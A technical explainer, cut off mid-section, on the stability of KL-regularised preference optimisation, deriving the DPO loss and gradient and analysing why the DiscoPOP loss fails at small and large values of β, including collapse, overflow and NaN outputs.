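# Stability of KL-regularised preference optimisation: collapse, non-finite outputs and gradient control

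## The objective, its gradient and the ways a training run fails

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then usually train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference optimisation, people or a judge model compare responses to the same prompt, and further training makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. The comparisons cover only a small fraction of what the model can write, so most methods also keep it close to a frozen copy of itself. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the frozen copy, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, is called the *reference model*. The distance between them is usually measured by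 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises that distance.

Training runs have failed both with β too small and with β too large. Some learned nothing, some produced gibberish and some stopped on a numerical error. It is often unclear whether the cause is β itself, the shape of the loss, the size of the gradients or the optimiser, and distinguishing these causes takes a little mathematics.

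The KL penalty predates chatbots. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a neural network on melodies, then improved it by reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a KL penalty to preserve what it had learned from the data. The paper did the same for molecules written as strings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Human labellers compared texts, a second network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raised the predicted reward while the penalty limited how far the policy moved from the original model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to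 train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO took some months to catch on, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes to the search for the right data and settings, above all surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β used DPO in October 2023, followed by Llama 3 Instruct and the Tülu models.

### The objective and its solution

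Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give that response. The KL-regularised objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. For a sense of scale, Ziegler and colleagues steered their sentiment model to a KL of 10 on continuations of 24 tokens, so a typical continuation was about e^10, or 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Implementations estimate the average from samples. In the common form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, they subtract β times the log-ratio at each generated token and add the reward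 model's score at the end. The choice of estimator has consequences of its own, which a later section takes up.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the KL penalty (β = 0), the optimal policy collapses, putting all its probability on the one response with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty also guards against errors in the reward model, which is reliable only on text like its training data. A policy that moves far enough from that text will produce responses that the reward model overrates.

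With β above zero the optimum has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log(π/π_ref) − r/β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), repairs that and leaves behind a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

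π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

The optimal policy depends strongly on β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to unit variance and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. If two responses differ in reward by one standard deviation, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better one over the other by 2.7 at β = 1, by 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by about 3 × 10^14 at β = 0.03. The optimal policy approaches the reference model as β grows and concentrates on the single highest-reward response as β shrinks. One would therefore expect a large β to prevent learning and a small β to ruin the text.

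That expectation applies to the optimum, which a finite run may not reach. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policies and the estimated optimum after two million episodes, though longer training largely closed it. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences.

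### From comparisons to the DPO loss

DPO needs one more ingredient, a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

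Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimal policy round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Let y_c be the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, and define the margin

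Δ = log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))

The margin Δ is how much more the policy favours the chosen response than the reference model does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the observed choice is σ(βΔ). Minimising the negative log-likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), averaged over the preference pairs.

The DPO loss does not compute a KL divergence, and sources disagree on how firmly β controls the divergence. Lambert writes that β sets the KL distance explicitly, because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that β. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, hold that the constraint applies only at the optimal solution and not on the way to it. Measurements by Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, support the second view. In a four-billion-parameter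 model trained at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence first rose and then fell as β increased.

### The gradient, with one pair worked through

The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter of the network. By the chain rule it is the slope of the loss in the margin times the gradient of the margin. Since −log σ(βΔ) equals log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), the slope is

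−β · e^(−βΔ)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β · σ(−βΔ)

and the whole gradient is −βσ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to ∇Δ, which is therefore ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x). A step against the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy still is about the pair. (Anyone checking this against Rafailov and colleagues should use the formula in the body of their paper, because the appendix exchanges the chosen and rejected responses inside the sigmoid.)

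Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so Δ = 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693, and the slope is −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. Some steps later, the policy gives the chosen response −50 and the rejected one −65. The first has risen by 10 and the second has fallen by 10, so Δ = 20 and βΔ = 2. The loss is then 0.127 and the slope is −0.1 × 0.119 = −0.0119, about a quarter of its initial size.

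A margin of 20 can also arise when both responses become less probable. If the chosen response's log-probability falls to −70 and the rejected one's to −85, Δ is again 20. The loss and the slope are the same as before because they depend only on Δ, but the chosen response is now 22,000 times less probable than it was. Lambert describes this joint fall as one of DPO's core issues and adds that its practical effect is not well known.

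Other values of β change both the strength of the first push and how long it lasts:

| β | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 20 | Loss at Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.0045 | 0.598 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.0119 | 0.127 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.000000002 | 0.000000002 |

At β = 1 the pair's gradient starts large and is almost zero by Δ = 20, whereas at β = 0.01 it starts a hundred times smaller and has barely shrunk by the same point. A small β therefore allows a large final margin, but training approaches that margin slowly, and a run of fixed length may end long before reaching it.

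The slope also never exceeds β in size, because σ(−βΔ) stays below one however badly the policy ranks a pair. If the gradient norm (the length of the whole gradient vector) of a DPO run becomes very large at an ordinary β, the cause must be ∇Δ, which depends on how sharply the two log-probabilities change with the parameters.

### What "non-convex" means here

The DPO loss is convex in the margin Δ, meaning that its slope never decreases as Δ grows. The slope rises from −β where Δ is very negative towards zero where Δ is large, and the second derivative, β²σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ), is positive everywhere. Descent on a convex function of one variable cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point.

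The loss is not convex in the parameters, because Δ is a nonlinear function of billions of them. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, tested their optimiser on both convex and non-convex objectives. Their convex example was logistic regression, which applies this kind of loss to a score that is linear in the parameters, and their non-convex examples included multi-layer networks.

Below, "non-convex loss" means a loss that is non-convex *in the margin* Δ, so its slope decreases somewhere as Δ increases. Every loss is non-convex in the parameters of a deep network, so using the term in that sense would not distinguish one loss from another. If the slope also changes sign, descent can trap a pair at a margin well short of the best one. Convexity does not guarantee a minimum. The DPO loss on a single pair has none, since it keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows.

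### From gradient to step: SGD, AdamW and clipping

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of pairs, computes the gradient g of their average loss and updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ − α · g

where α is the learning rate. Under SGD, a tenfold cut in β at the start of training has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the learning rate, because the initial slope is exactly −β/2. Kruzhilov checked this proportionality in real runs and found that it held to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range of β.

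Most preference training uses AdamW instead, a variant of the Adam optimiser of Kingma and Ba. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). With the usual settings each step computes

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

and then, after a correction for the fact that both averages start from zero, moves the parameter by −α · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, normally 10^(−8). The division by √v makes the step depend on how consistent the gradient is, far more than on how large it is. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, m and √v both become ten times smaller and the factor cancels. Lowering β under AdamW therefore does much less to the speed of training than it does under SGD.

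The W in AdamW stands for weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) moved this decay outside the division so that the running averages no longer distort it. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls AdamW the default optimiser in many frameworks and gives 0.01 as a common decay weight. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the decay weight defaults to zero, which makes AdamW the same as plain Adam. Rafailov and colleagues ran the original DPO experiments with RMSprop instead, an older optimiser that also divides by a running estimate of gradient size. They used a learning rate of 10^(−6) and, for most tasks, β = 0.1.

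The cancellation is incomplete in two cases. The first is when a gradient is so small that ε matters. A parameter whose gradient stays at 10^(−8) gets half the normal step, and one at 10^(−9) gets one eleventh, so a small enough β slows AdamW too. Kruzhilov observed this in practice. The second is when a gradient changes suddenly, because the averages absorb only a constant factor. If a gradient has long been steady and then jumps to a hundred times its size for one batch, m becomes 10.9 times its old value and √v 3.3 times, so the step is about 3.3 times the normal one. With SGD, the step would be a hundred times the normal one. A report of large gradients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the optimiser.

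Gradient clipping is a more direct safeguard. It replaces the gradient by

g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the gradient norm and c a chosen maximum. With c = 1, a gradient of norm 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length and keeps its direction, and a gradient of norm 0.3 passes unchanged. Hugging Face sets c to 1 by default and logs the norm as it stood before clipping, so a logged value of 40 does not mean that the optimiser received a gradient of that length. Clipping that acts at nearly every step biases the training and has a cost, which the CantoneseLLM runs illustrate later. Reinforcement-learning methods such as PPO and GRPO also have a device called clipping. It limits how much a change in a token's probability can count, and it does nothing to the gradient norm.

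### Number formats

Computers store the quantities in these formulas with a limited range and a limited precision. Training uses mainly three formats:

| Format | Bits | Largest finite value | Significant decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | about 3.40 × 10^38 | about 7 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | about 3.39 × 10^38 | 2 to 3 |
| float16 | 16 | 65,504 | 3 to 4 |

Bfloat16 has the same range as float32 but less precision. Near a log-probability of −60, adjacent bfloat16 values are 0.25 apart. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but has a smaller range, so exponentials overflow sooner: e^x exceeds the largest float16 value at x ≈ 11.1, and the largest float32 or bfloat16 value at x ≈ 88.7. Hugging Face's trainer uses bfloat16 by default.

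A result too large for its format becomes infinity, and infinity minus infinity or zero times infinity yields NaN ("not a number"). A naive implementation of the DPO loss can produce both. In float32 with βΔ = −100, e^100 overflows to infinity, so σ(−100) evaluates to 0 and its logarithm to minus infinity, although the correct value is −100. The gradient becomes NaN, because the chain rule multiplies the derivative of the logarithm, now infinite, by the derivative of the sigmoid, now zero. Library routines for log σ rearrange the algebra to avoid the overflow, and the code that Rafailov and colleagues published calls such a routine. In float32, e^(−βΔ) overflows at a margin of about −890 when β = 0.1 and about −18 when β = 5.

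### Three kinds of failure

A training run can fail by leaving the policy close to where it began, with margins and KL divergence near zero. This can happen when β is very large, because the loss gradient shrinks towards zero while the margin is still small, or when β is very small, because the updates may be too small to change the policy much. Only the margin or the KL divergence can show whether the policy has moved, because the loss can be misleading. At β = 0.001, a pair with a margin of 20 has a DPO loss of 0.683, close to the 0.693 expected from a run that has learned nothing.

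In the cases below, **collapse** means that the policy moves and its text permanently loses quality or variety. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from a run that maximised a sentiment score with no KL penalty. Two separate continuations of the same passage began with the same words, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". An entropy bonus, which rewards variety but does not tie the policy to a reference model, made the samples more varied but still nonsensical. Rafailov and colleagues got a similar result without reinforcement learning, from a baseline that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weight σ(−βΔ). Asked to summarise a Reddit post, the trained model repeated the word "when" line after line. Without that weight, training keeps lowering a rejected response's log-probability at full strength, however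 improbable the response has become.

Korbak and colleagues list perplexity (how improbable a text is to a language model), entropy and the frequency of repetitions as ways to detect collapse. Raheja and Pochhi give conflicting explanations of mode collapse in their survey, attributing it to overly strong KL penalties in the introduction and to weak ones later. The formula for the optimum supports the later explanation, since a strong penalty pulls the policy back towards the more varied reference model.

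A policy trained on the wrong objective can produce bad output without collapsing. In a run by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, but the text was still coherent natural language.

A training run can fail when a computation leaves the range of its number format and puts a NaN or infinite value into the loss or gradient. Arithmetic on NaN produces more NaN, so a single NaN in the gradient makes the gradient norm NaN. Clipping then multiplies the entire gradient by NaN, and one update can destroy every parameter. Clipping also fails on an infinite gradient, because dividing the clipping threshold c by an infinite norm gives zero, and zero times infinity is NaN. The log may not show when this happens, since Hugging Face's trainer by default filters NaN and infinite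 losses out of what it records. The gradients need not have been growing beforehand, as one overflow inside an exponential can produce a NaN even if every earlier gradient was of ordinary size.

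## The DiscoPOP loss, which trains only at moderate regularisation strengths

DPO derives its loss, −log σ(βΔ), from a model of human choice, but any function of the scaled margin βΔ can replace it. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ), falls linearly to zero at βΔ = 1 and stays there. The squared loss, (βΔ − 1)², also penalises scaled margins above 1. People designed these alternatives by hand until Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used a language model to propose new losses in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. The loss they chose from its proposals, DiscoPOP, did slightly better than DPO in chat tests at β = 0.05, the only value used in the search. On a smaller task, it trained successfully for β between 0.025 and 1 and failed at 0.01, 2.5 and 5.

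### How GPT-4 searched for a loss

Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a machine-learning researcher testing loss functions. Each reply had to contain a line of reasoning, a name for the new loss and its Python code. For each preference pair, the code received the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model, and had to return one loss. The prompt also specified that β was 0.05. To start the search, they showed GPT-4 four losses designed by people, including DPO's, with their scores.

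If a proposal failed a basic test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If it passed, Lu and colleagues used it to train a chat model based on Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma. Each run made two epochs (passes through the data) over about 7,000 preference pairs and took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The settings were AdamW, a learning rate of 5 × 10^(−7) and β = 0.05. The researchers then scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 0 to 10, gave GPT-4 the score and asked for the next proposal.

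The published log of one run contains both sensible variations and plain misreadings. GPT-4's first proposal scored 7.71, and GPT-4 wrongly remarked that it had beaten the hinge and squared losses, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84. An attempt at label smoothing, which stops a model from becoming too certain, scored only 6.43. A later proposal that halved the weight of pairs with a negative margin reached 7.94. The scores still seem to have guided the search, since GPT-4 did worse without them in a trial of the same procedure on image classification. Sakana AI, which ran the project with groups at Oxford and Cambridge, found that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could also propose suitable losses.

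*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a different kind of search, over functions with adjustable parameters, in which the loss is tuned on simulated robot-control tasks and then transferred to language models. Lu and colleagues scored every candidate directly on chat, which is closer to the intended use, but only at β = 0.05, so the scores did not penalise a loss that failed at other values.

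### The choice of DiscoPOP and its results in 2024

Lu and colleagues catalogued the seven best of about 100 proposed losses, which scored between 7.900 and 7.978, compared with 7.888 for DPO. These leads are small. A DPO model that Hugging Face had trained by the same recipe scored 7.810, so the two DPO models differed by 0.078, almost as much as the best new loss's lead of 0.090 over DPO.

The loss that became DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, with a score of 7.916. GPT-4 had named it the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML). Lu and colleagues chose it for its consistently good results on tasks outside the search and its unusual shape. The top scorer on MT-Bench did worse than DPO on the next chat test, so the search ranking was a poor predictor of later results.

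That test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model chooses between the trained model's answer and one from GPT-4. A length-controlled version of the score corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. Lu and colleagues also trained on about 8,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries that people had preferred. The ranges are standard errors:

| Test (2024) | DPO | DiscoPOP |
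|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.888 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 | 11.23 ± 0.97% | 13.21 ± 1.02% |
| The same, length-controlled | 12.81 ± 0.66% | 14.78 ± 0.67% |
| Summaries, wins against the human choice | 88.27 ± 1.07% | 87.63 ± 1.10% |
| The same, length-controlled | 82.82% | 81.88% |

DiscoPOP's two-point gain on AlpacaEval is about 1.4 times its standard error, or 2.1 times in the length-controlled version. Hugging Face's DPO model reached 14.73 per cent on the length-controlled score, level with DiscoPOP. DPO was slightly ahead on summarisation, although the documentation for Hugging Face's trainer lists that among the tasks on which DiscoPOP outperformed other losses. The 2024 results suggest that DiscoPOP was about as good as DPO at β = 0.05 and perhaps a little better at chat.

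### The formula

DiscoPOP is a weighted average of two losses, with weights that depend on the margin:

f(βΔ) = (1 − w) · log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) + w · e^(−βΔ), where w = σ(βΔ/τ) and τ = 0.05

The first component is DPO's logistic loss and the second is the exponential loss. For a pair that the policy ranks wrongly, w is near zero and the logistic loss dominates. For a pair with a clearly positive margin, w is near one and the exponential loss takes over. The constant τ sets how abruptly the weight switches. At β = 0.05, w rises from 0.12 at a margin of −2 to 0.88 at a margin of 2. (Lu and colleagues print the formula three times, twice with a sign error. The version here agrees with GPT-4's code and with the loss values they publish.)

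Both components fall as the margin Δ grows, but their weighted average rises around Δ = 0 because the weight moves quickly from the smaller loss to the larger one. At Δ = 0 the logistic loss is 0.693 and the exponential loss is 1. Lu and colleagues give the local minimum as Δ = −2.3714, with a loss of 0.7859, and the local maximum as Δ = 1.44012, with a loss of 0.8783. Outside this range, the loss falls as the margin grows, as DPO's does.

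Their table labels the two positions as values of βΔ, but they must be values of Δ at β = 0.05. The formula gives the published value of 0.7859 when Δ = −2.3714 and β = 0.05, but gives 2.46 when βΔ = −2.3714.

### Nine values of β on film reviews

Lu and colleagues used GPT-2, a much smaller model, to study how β affects the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on IMDb film reviews. The policy received the first two to eight tokens of a review and continued it for up to 60 tokens. Preference training was meant to make the continuations positive, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They trained with nine values of β between 0.01 and 5, for three epochs each, using AdamW and an initial learning rate of 5 × 10^(−5), a hundred times the rate in the search.

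Training converged for the six values from 0.025 to 1. At 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP reached a higher reward than DPO with a smaller KL divergence. At 0.5 and 1, the KL divergence of both methods rose, although a stronger penalty should lower it. Kruzhilov's DPO runs showed a similar rise over part of their β range.

At β = 0.01, the policy got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15. At β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked and then dropped to zero, and the model's outputs became NaN. Lu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss. The next section tests that explanation.

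They suggest that the loss struggled at both ends of the range because the search had only used β = 0.05. That is plausible, but it does not explain why a tenfold or twentyfold increase in β did no harm while a fivefold cut did. For the run at 0.01, they hypothesise more specifically that training was stuck in the dip to the left of zero. This can be checked against the formula.

### Why the run at β = 0.01 went the wrong way

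The calculations in this subsection are not in the paper by Lu and colleagues, but they need nothing beyond its formula. Every pair starts at Δ = 0, where w = ½. The slope of the loss there, per unit of βΔ, has three parts:

- The weight w changes at a rate of 1/(4τ) = 5, and each unit of weight moved from the logistic to the exponential loss adds 1 − 0.693 = 0.307. The product is +1.534.
- The logistic loss has a slope of −0.5 and half the weight, which contributes −0.25.
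- The exponential loss has a slope of −1 and half the weight, which contributes −0.5.

The total slope is +0.78, whereas DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so DPO's first steps raise the margins, while DiscoPOP's first steps lower them and make the rejected responses more probable relative to the chosen ones. This happens at every β. Lu and colleagues call the gradient at this point negative and find that surprising, but the formula gives a positive gradient. A negative one would be normal, since DPO's slope is negative everywhere. They suggest that the region where the loss rises with the margin may help by introducing a curriculum, in which pairs are learned in some order, or by adding some randomness.

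How far the margins can fall before the slope turns round depends on β. The dip and the hump sit at fixed values of βΔ, about −0.119 and +0.072, so their positions in Δ are the published ones multiplied by 0.05/β:

| β | Dip, in Δ | Hump, in Δ | Odds shift towards the rejected response at the dip | Result on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | +7.2 | 140,000-fold | mostly negative reviews |
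| 0.025 | −4.7 | +2.9 | 115-fold | converged |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | +1.4 | 11-fold | converged |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | +0.72 | 3.3-fold | converged |
| 0.25 | −0.47 | +0.29 | 1.6-fold | converged |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | +0.14 | 1.3-fold | converged |
| 1 | −0.12 | +0.07 | 1.1-fold | converged |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | +0.03 | 1.05-fold | NaN |
| 5 | −0.02 | +0.01 | 1.02-fold | NaN |

At β = 1, a policy whose pairs sit in the dip has barely moved from the reference model on those pairs. At β = 0.01, such a policy favours the rejected response about 140,000 times as strongly as the reference model does. In the IMDb data the rejected response is the less positive one, so the policy would write negative reviews, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues saw.

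A simple failure to learn fits the observation less well. A policy that had hardly moved would have kept writing the same mix of reviews as the fine-tuned GPT-2, and the description of the run as stuck in negative reviews suggests a definite shift. The optimiser also makes a standstill unlikely. At β = 0.01 the initial slope is only 0.0078 per unit of Δ, but all pairs push towards lower margins, and AdamW takes nearly full-size steps in that direction despite the small gradient. The most similar earlier case is the run in which Ziegler and colleagues reversed a sign by mistake, because there too the policy learned competently in the wrong direction.

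The runs at β = 0.025 and above escaped even though their first steps also lowered the margins. A likely reason is that the margins of different pairs drift apart during training. Suppose that they are spread evenly over a range centred on zero and that every pair has an equal influence on the policy. The average slope of the loss over the range is then the loss at its right end minus the loss at its left end, divided by its length. In a narrow range that average is positive, so training lowers the margins. Once the range extends beyond about ±0.21/β, the loss falls more on either side of the uphill stretch than it rises along it, so training raises the margins on average. The margins must reach ±21 for this to happen at β = 0.01, but only ±8 at 0.025 and ±4 at 0.05.

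This account is simplified, since real margins do not spread evenly and pairs differ in their influence. It also does not predict exactly where between β = 0.01 and β = 0.025 training should start to fail. The hypothesis would be easy to test, because most margins in the failed run should lie near −12, but Lu and colleagues do not report them. Another test would be a run at β = 0.01 with τ reduced to 0.01, which would shrink the dip without changing β.

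### Pairs left in the dip

Lu and colleagues examined where the IMDb training pairs ended up relative to the loss's dip at −2.37 and hump at 1.44. Only 1.35 per cent lay between the two, with 92.43 per cent to the right of the hump and 6.22 per cent to the left of the dip. They suspected that the pairs in between were noisy or wrongly labelled, and that the dip might be useful because it stops such pairs from pulling the policy further.

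Lu and colleagues could check their view on the IMDb data, because a classifier had scored the sentiment of every response. The chosen and rejected responses differed in score by 0.98 on average for pairs between the turning points and by 3.90 for all other pairs. The researchers take the small difference as support, since a label is hardest to get right when the two responses are nearly equal.

An apparent error in Lu and colleagues' table weakens the evidence. The table gives an average difference of 4.09 for pairs to the left of the dip and 1.14 for pairs to the right of the hump. With the stated shares, those figures would make the average over all pairs 1.32, but the table gives 3.86. Exchanging the two figures yields exactly 3.86. If they were swapped by mistake, the pairs to the left of the dip differ by only 1.14 on average, nearly as little as the pairs in between. In that case,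 close pairs are just the ones that the policy has not learned to rank correctly, and the dip need not be trapping them. A DPO-trained policy might well show the same pattern, but Lu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### A loss whose shape depended on β

The formula above corrects the one GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's code correctly applied β inside the logistic and exponential losses, but computed the weight from the unscaled margin, w = σ(Δ). The difference did not matter during the search because β was fixed at 0.05, so Δ and βΔ/0.05 were equal.

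At any other β the two versions differ, because the weight in GPT-4's code always switches over the same range of Δ while the component losses stretch or shrink with β. The slope of the code's loss at the starting point is 0.077 − 0.75β per unit of Δ, which changes sign near β = 0.10. By β = 0.25 the hump has gone and the loss falls everywhere. At β = 0.01 the loss climbs about 0.24 from dip to hump, compared with 0.09 in the corrected version. Someone who changed β to adjust the KL penalty would have unknowingly changed the shape of the loss as well.

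Five of the seven catalogued losses had a flaw of this kind, and in one GPT-4 had left out β. Lu and colleagues warn that a loss which changes shape with β may fail to converge or may collapse. They replaced every unscaled margin in the code with βΔ/τ, where τ = 0.05, and used the corrected losses for the IMDb runs, so the failures at β = 0.01, 2.5 and 5 occurred even with the correction.

With the correction, the loss has a fixed shape as a function of βΔ, but β still determines where the dip lies in terms of actual probabilities. β therefore controls both the strength of regularisation and the distance to a false minimum. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that later work give the loss several parameters that can be tuned separately. Hugging Face's trainer still offers DiscoPOP, with τ as a separate setting that defaults to 0.05. Its default β is 0.1, which puts the dip at Δ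 = −1.2 under the corrected formula, well inside the range that worked on IMDb.

### A non-convex loss that limits its slope

DiscoPOP's hump makes the loss non-convex, and it would be natural to blame non-convexity for both of its failures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, designed a non-convex loss for nearly the opposite purpose, to keep gradients bounded. It starts from the exponential loss e^(−z), where z is the scaled margin. That loss is convex, but its slope grows without limit for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. At z = −10 the slope is already about −22,000. Zhou and colleagues keep the exponential for larger margins and bend it over for smaller ones:

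ψ_a(z) = e^(−z) if z ≥ log(2/a), and a − (a²/4) · e^z if z < log(2/a)

The constant a is at least 2. At the joining point z = log(2/a), both pieces have the value a/2 and the slope −a/2, so the curve has no kink. The slope flattens on both sides of this point, as the exponential decays to the right and e^z shrinks to the left, where the loss levels off towards a. The slope therefore never exceeds a/2 in size. With a = 10 the limit is 5, and at z = −10 the slope is about −0.001. In this example only the convex loss has an enormous gradient, so non-convexity alone does not imply large gradients. The small slope also means that training almost ignores a pair that the policy ranks very wrongly, which helps if the label is wrong but does harm if it is correct.

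Unlike DiscoPOP, ψ_a falls everywhere, so it has no dip in which a pair could get stuck. The theory of Zhou and colleagues relies on this property and builds on proper losses, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. In ordinary classification, that framework leads to convex losses. Zhou and colleagues prove that a preference loss can be built on proper losses without being convex, provided that it strictly decreases as the margin grows, and that it can then be combined with any of a broad class of models of human choice. The theorem does not cover DiscoPOP, which rises between its dip and its hump. Nor does it cover the squared loss, which rises once the margin passes its target. The squared loss still scored 7.84 on MT-Bench, so lacking the guarantee does not by itself make a loss train badly. However, the squared loss rises only beyond its target, whereas DiscoPOP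 rises at the point where training begins.

Zhou and colleagues compared ψ_a with the plain exponential loss by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for 200 steps with AdamW. A judge model then compared the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with results averaged over two runs:

| a | Joining point | Largest slope | Wins against the exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 1.5 | 53.0% |
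| 6 | −1.10 | 3 | 54.5% |
| 10 | −1.61 | 5 | 44.6% |

The loss with a = 10 differs least from the exponential, yet its result is the furthest from an even split. This suggests that the results are quite noisy, and Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a toy that supports no firm conclusions. They also clipped gradients to a norm of 1, which would have limited the exponential loss's large gradients, so the comparison does not measure how much the bounded slope would help without clipping.

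## The DiscoPOP runs that ended in NaN: overflow or large gradients?

In the IMDb runs at β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked and dropped to 0, and then the outputs became NaN. Lu and colleagues suspect a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss and suggest gradient clipping. That cause is unlikely, because the slope of their loss never exceeds DPO's limit at the same β. Numerical overflow is a better explanation. If a program evaluates the formula term by term, one badly misranked pair is enough to produce a NaN, and less misranking is needed as β increases.

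The calculations in the next three subsections follow from the formula and code in the paper by Lu and colleagues, but do not appear there.

### How steep the loss can get

As a function of the scaled margin βΔ, the corrected DiscoPOP loss has a slope of at most 0.82, which it reaches just to the left of Δ = 0. To the right of the hump, the loss falls at a rate of at most 0.75. Far to the left, where the logistic component dominates, the slope approaches −1 but never reaches it. The slope in Δ is β times the slope in βΔ, so its magnitude always stays below β, as it does for DPO.

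At β = 5, the uphill stretch has a maximum slope of 4.1. A pair that the policy ranks very wrongly has a slope of almost 5 under either loss, so DiscoPOP is not steepest in its non-convex part. The increase from the last successful run is also modest, since the maximum uphill slope was 0.82 at β = 1 and 2.0 at β = 2.5. AdamW cancels most of a constant factor like this. An enormous gradient norm would have to come from ∇Δ, as in DPO.

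The non-convex part could also have caused trouble because its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, grows with β². At β = 5 the slope swings from +4.1 at Δ = −0.003 to −3.8 at Δ = +0.048, whereas at β = 1 the same swing takes five times as much movement in the margin. A small update can carry a pair across such a narrow region and reverse its gradient. These reversals might have contributed to the spike in the loss, although Lu and colleagues publish no measurements that would show it. Clipping would do little to prevent the reversals, because it shortens a gradient without changing its direction.

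### Zero times infinity

GPT-4's code computes the logistic component of the loss with a library routine for log σ that avoids overflow, but it computes the exponential component by applying the plain exponential function to −βΔ and then multiplying the result by the weight w. If the corrected code still does this, it fails on a badly misranked pair.

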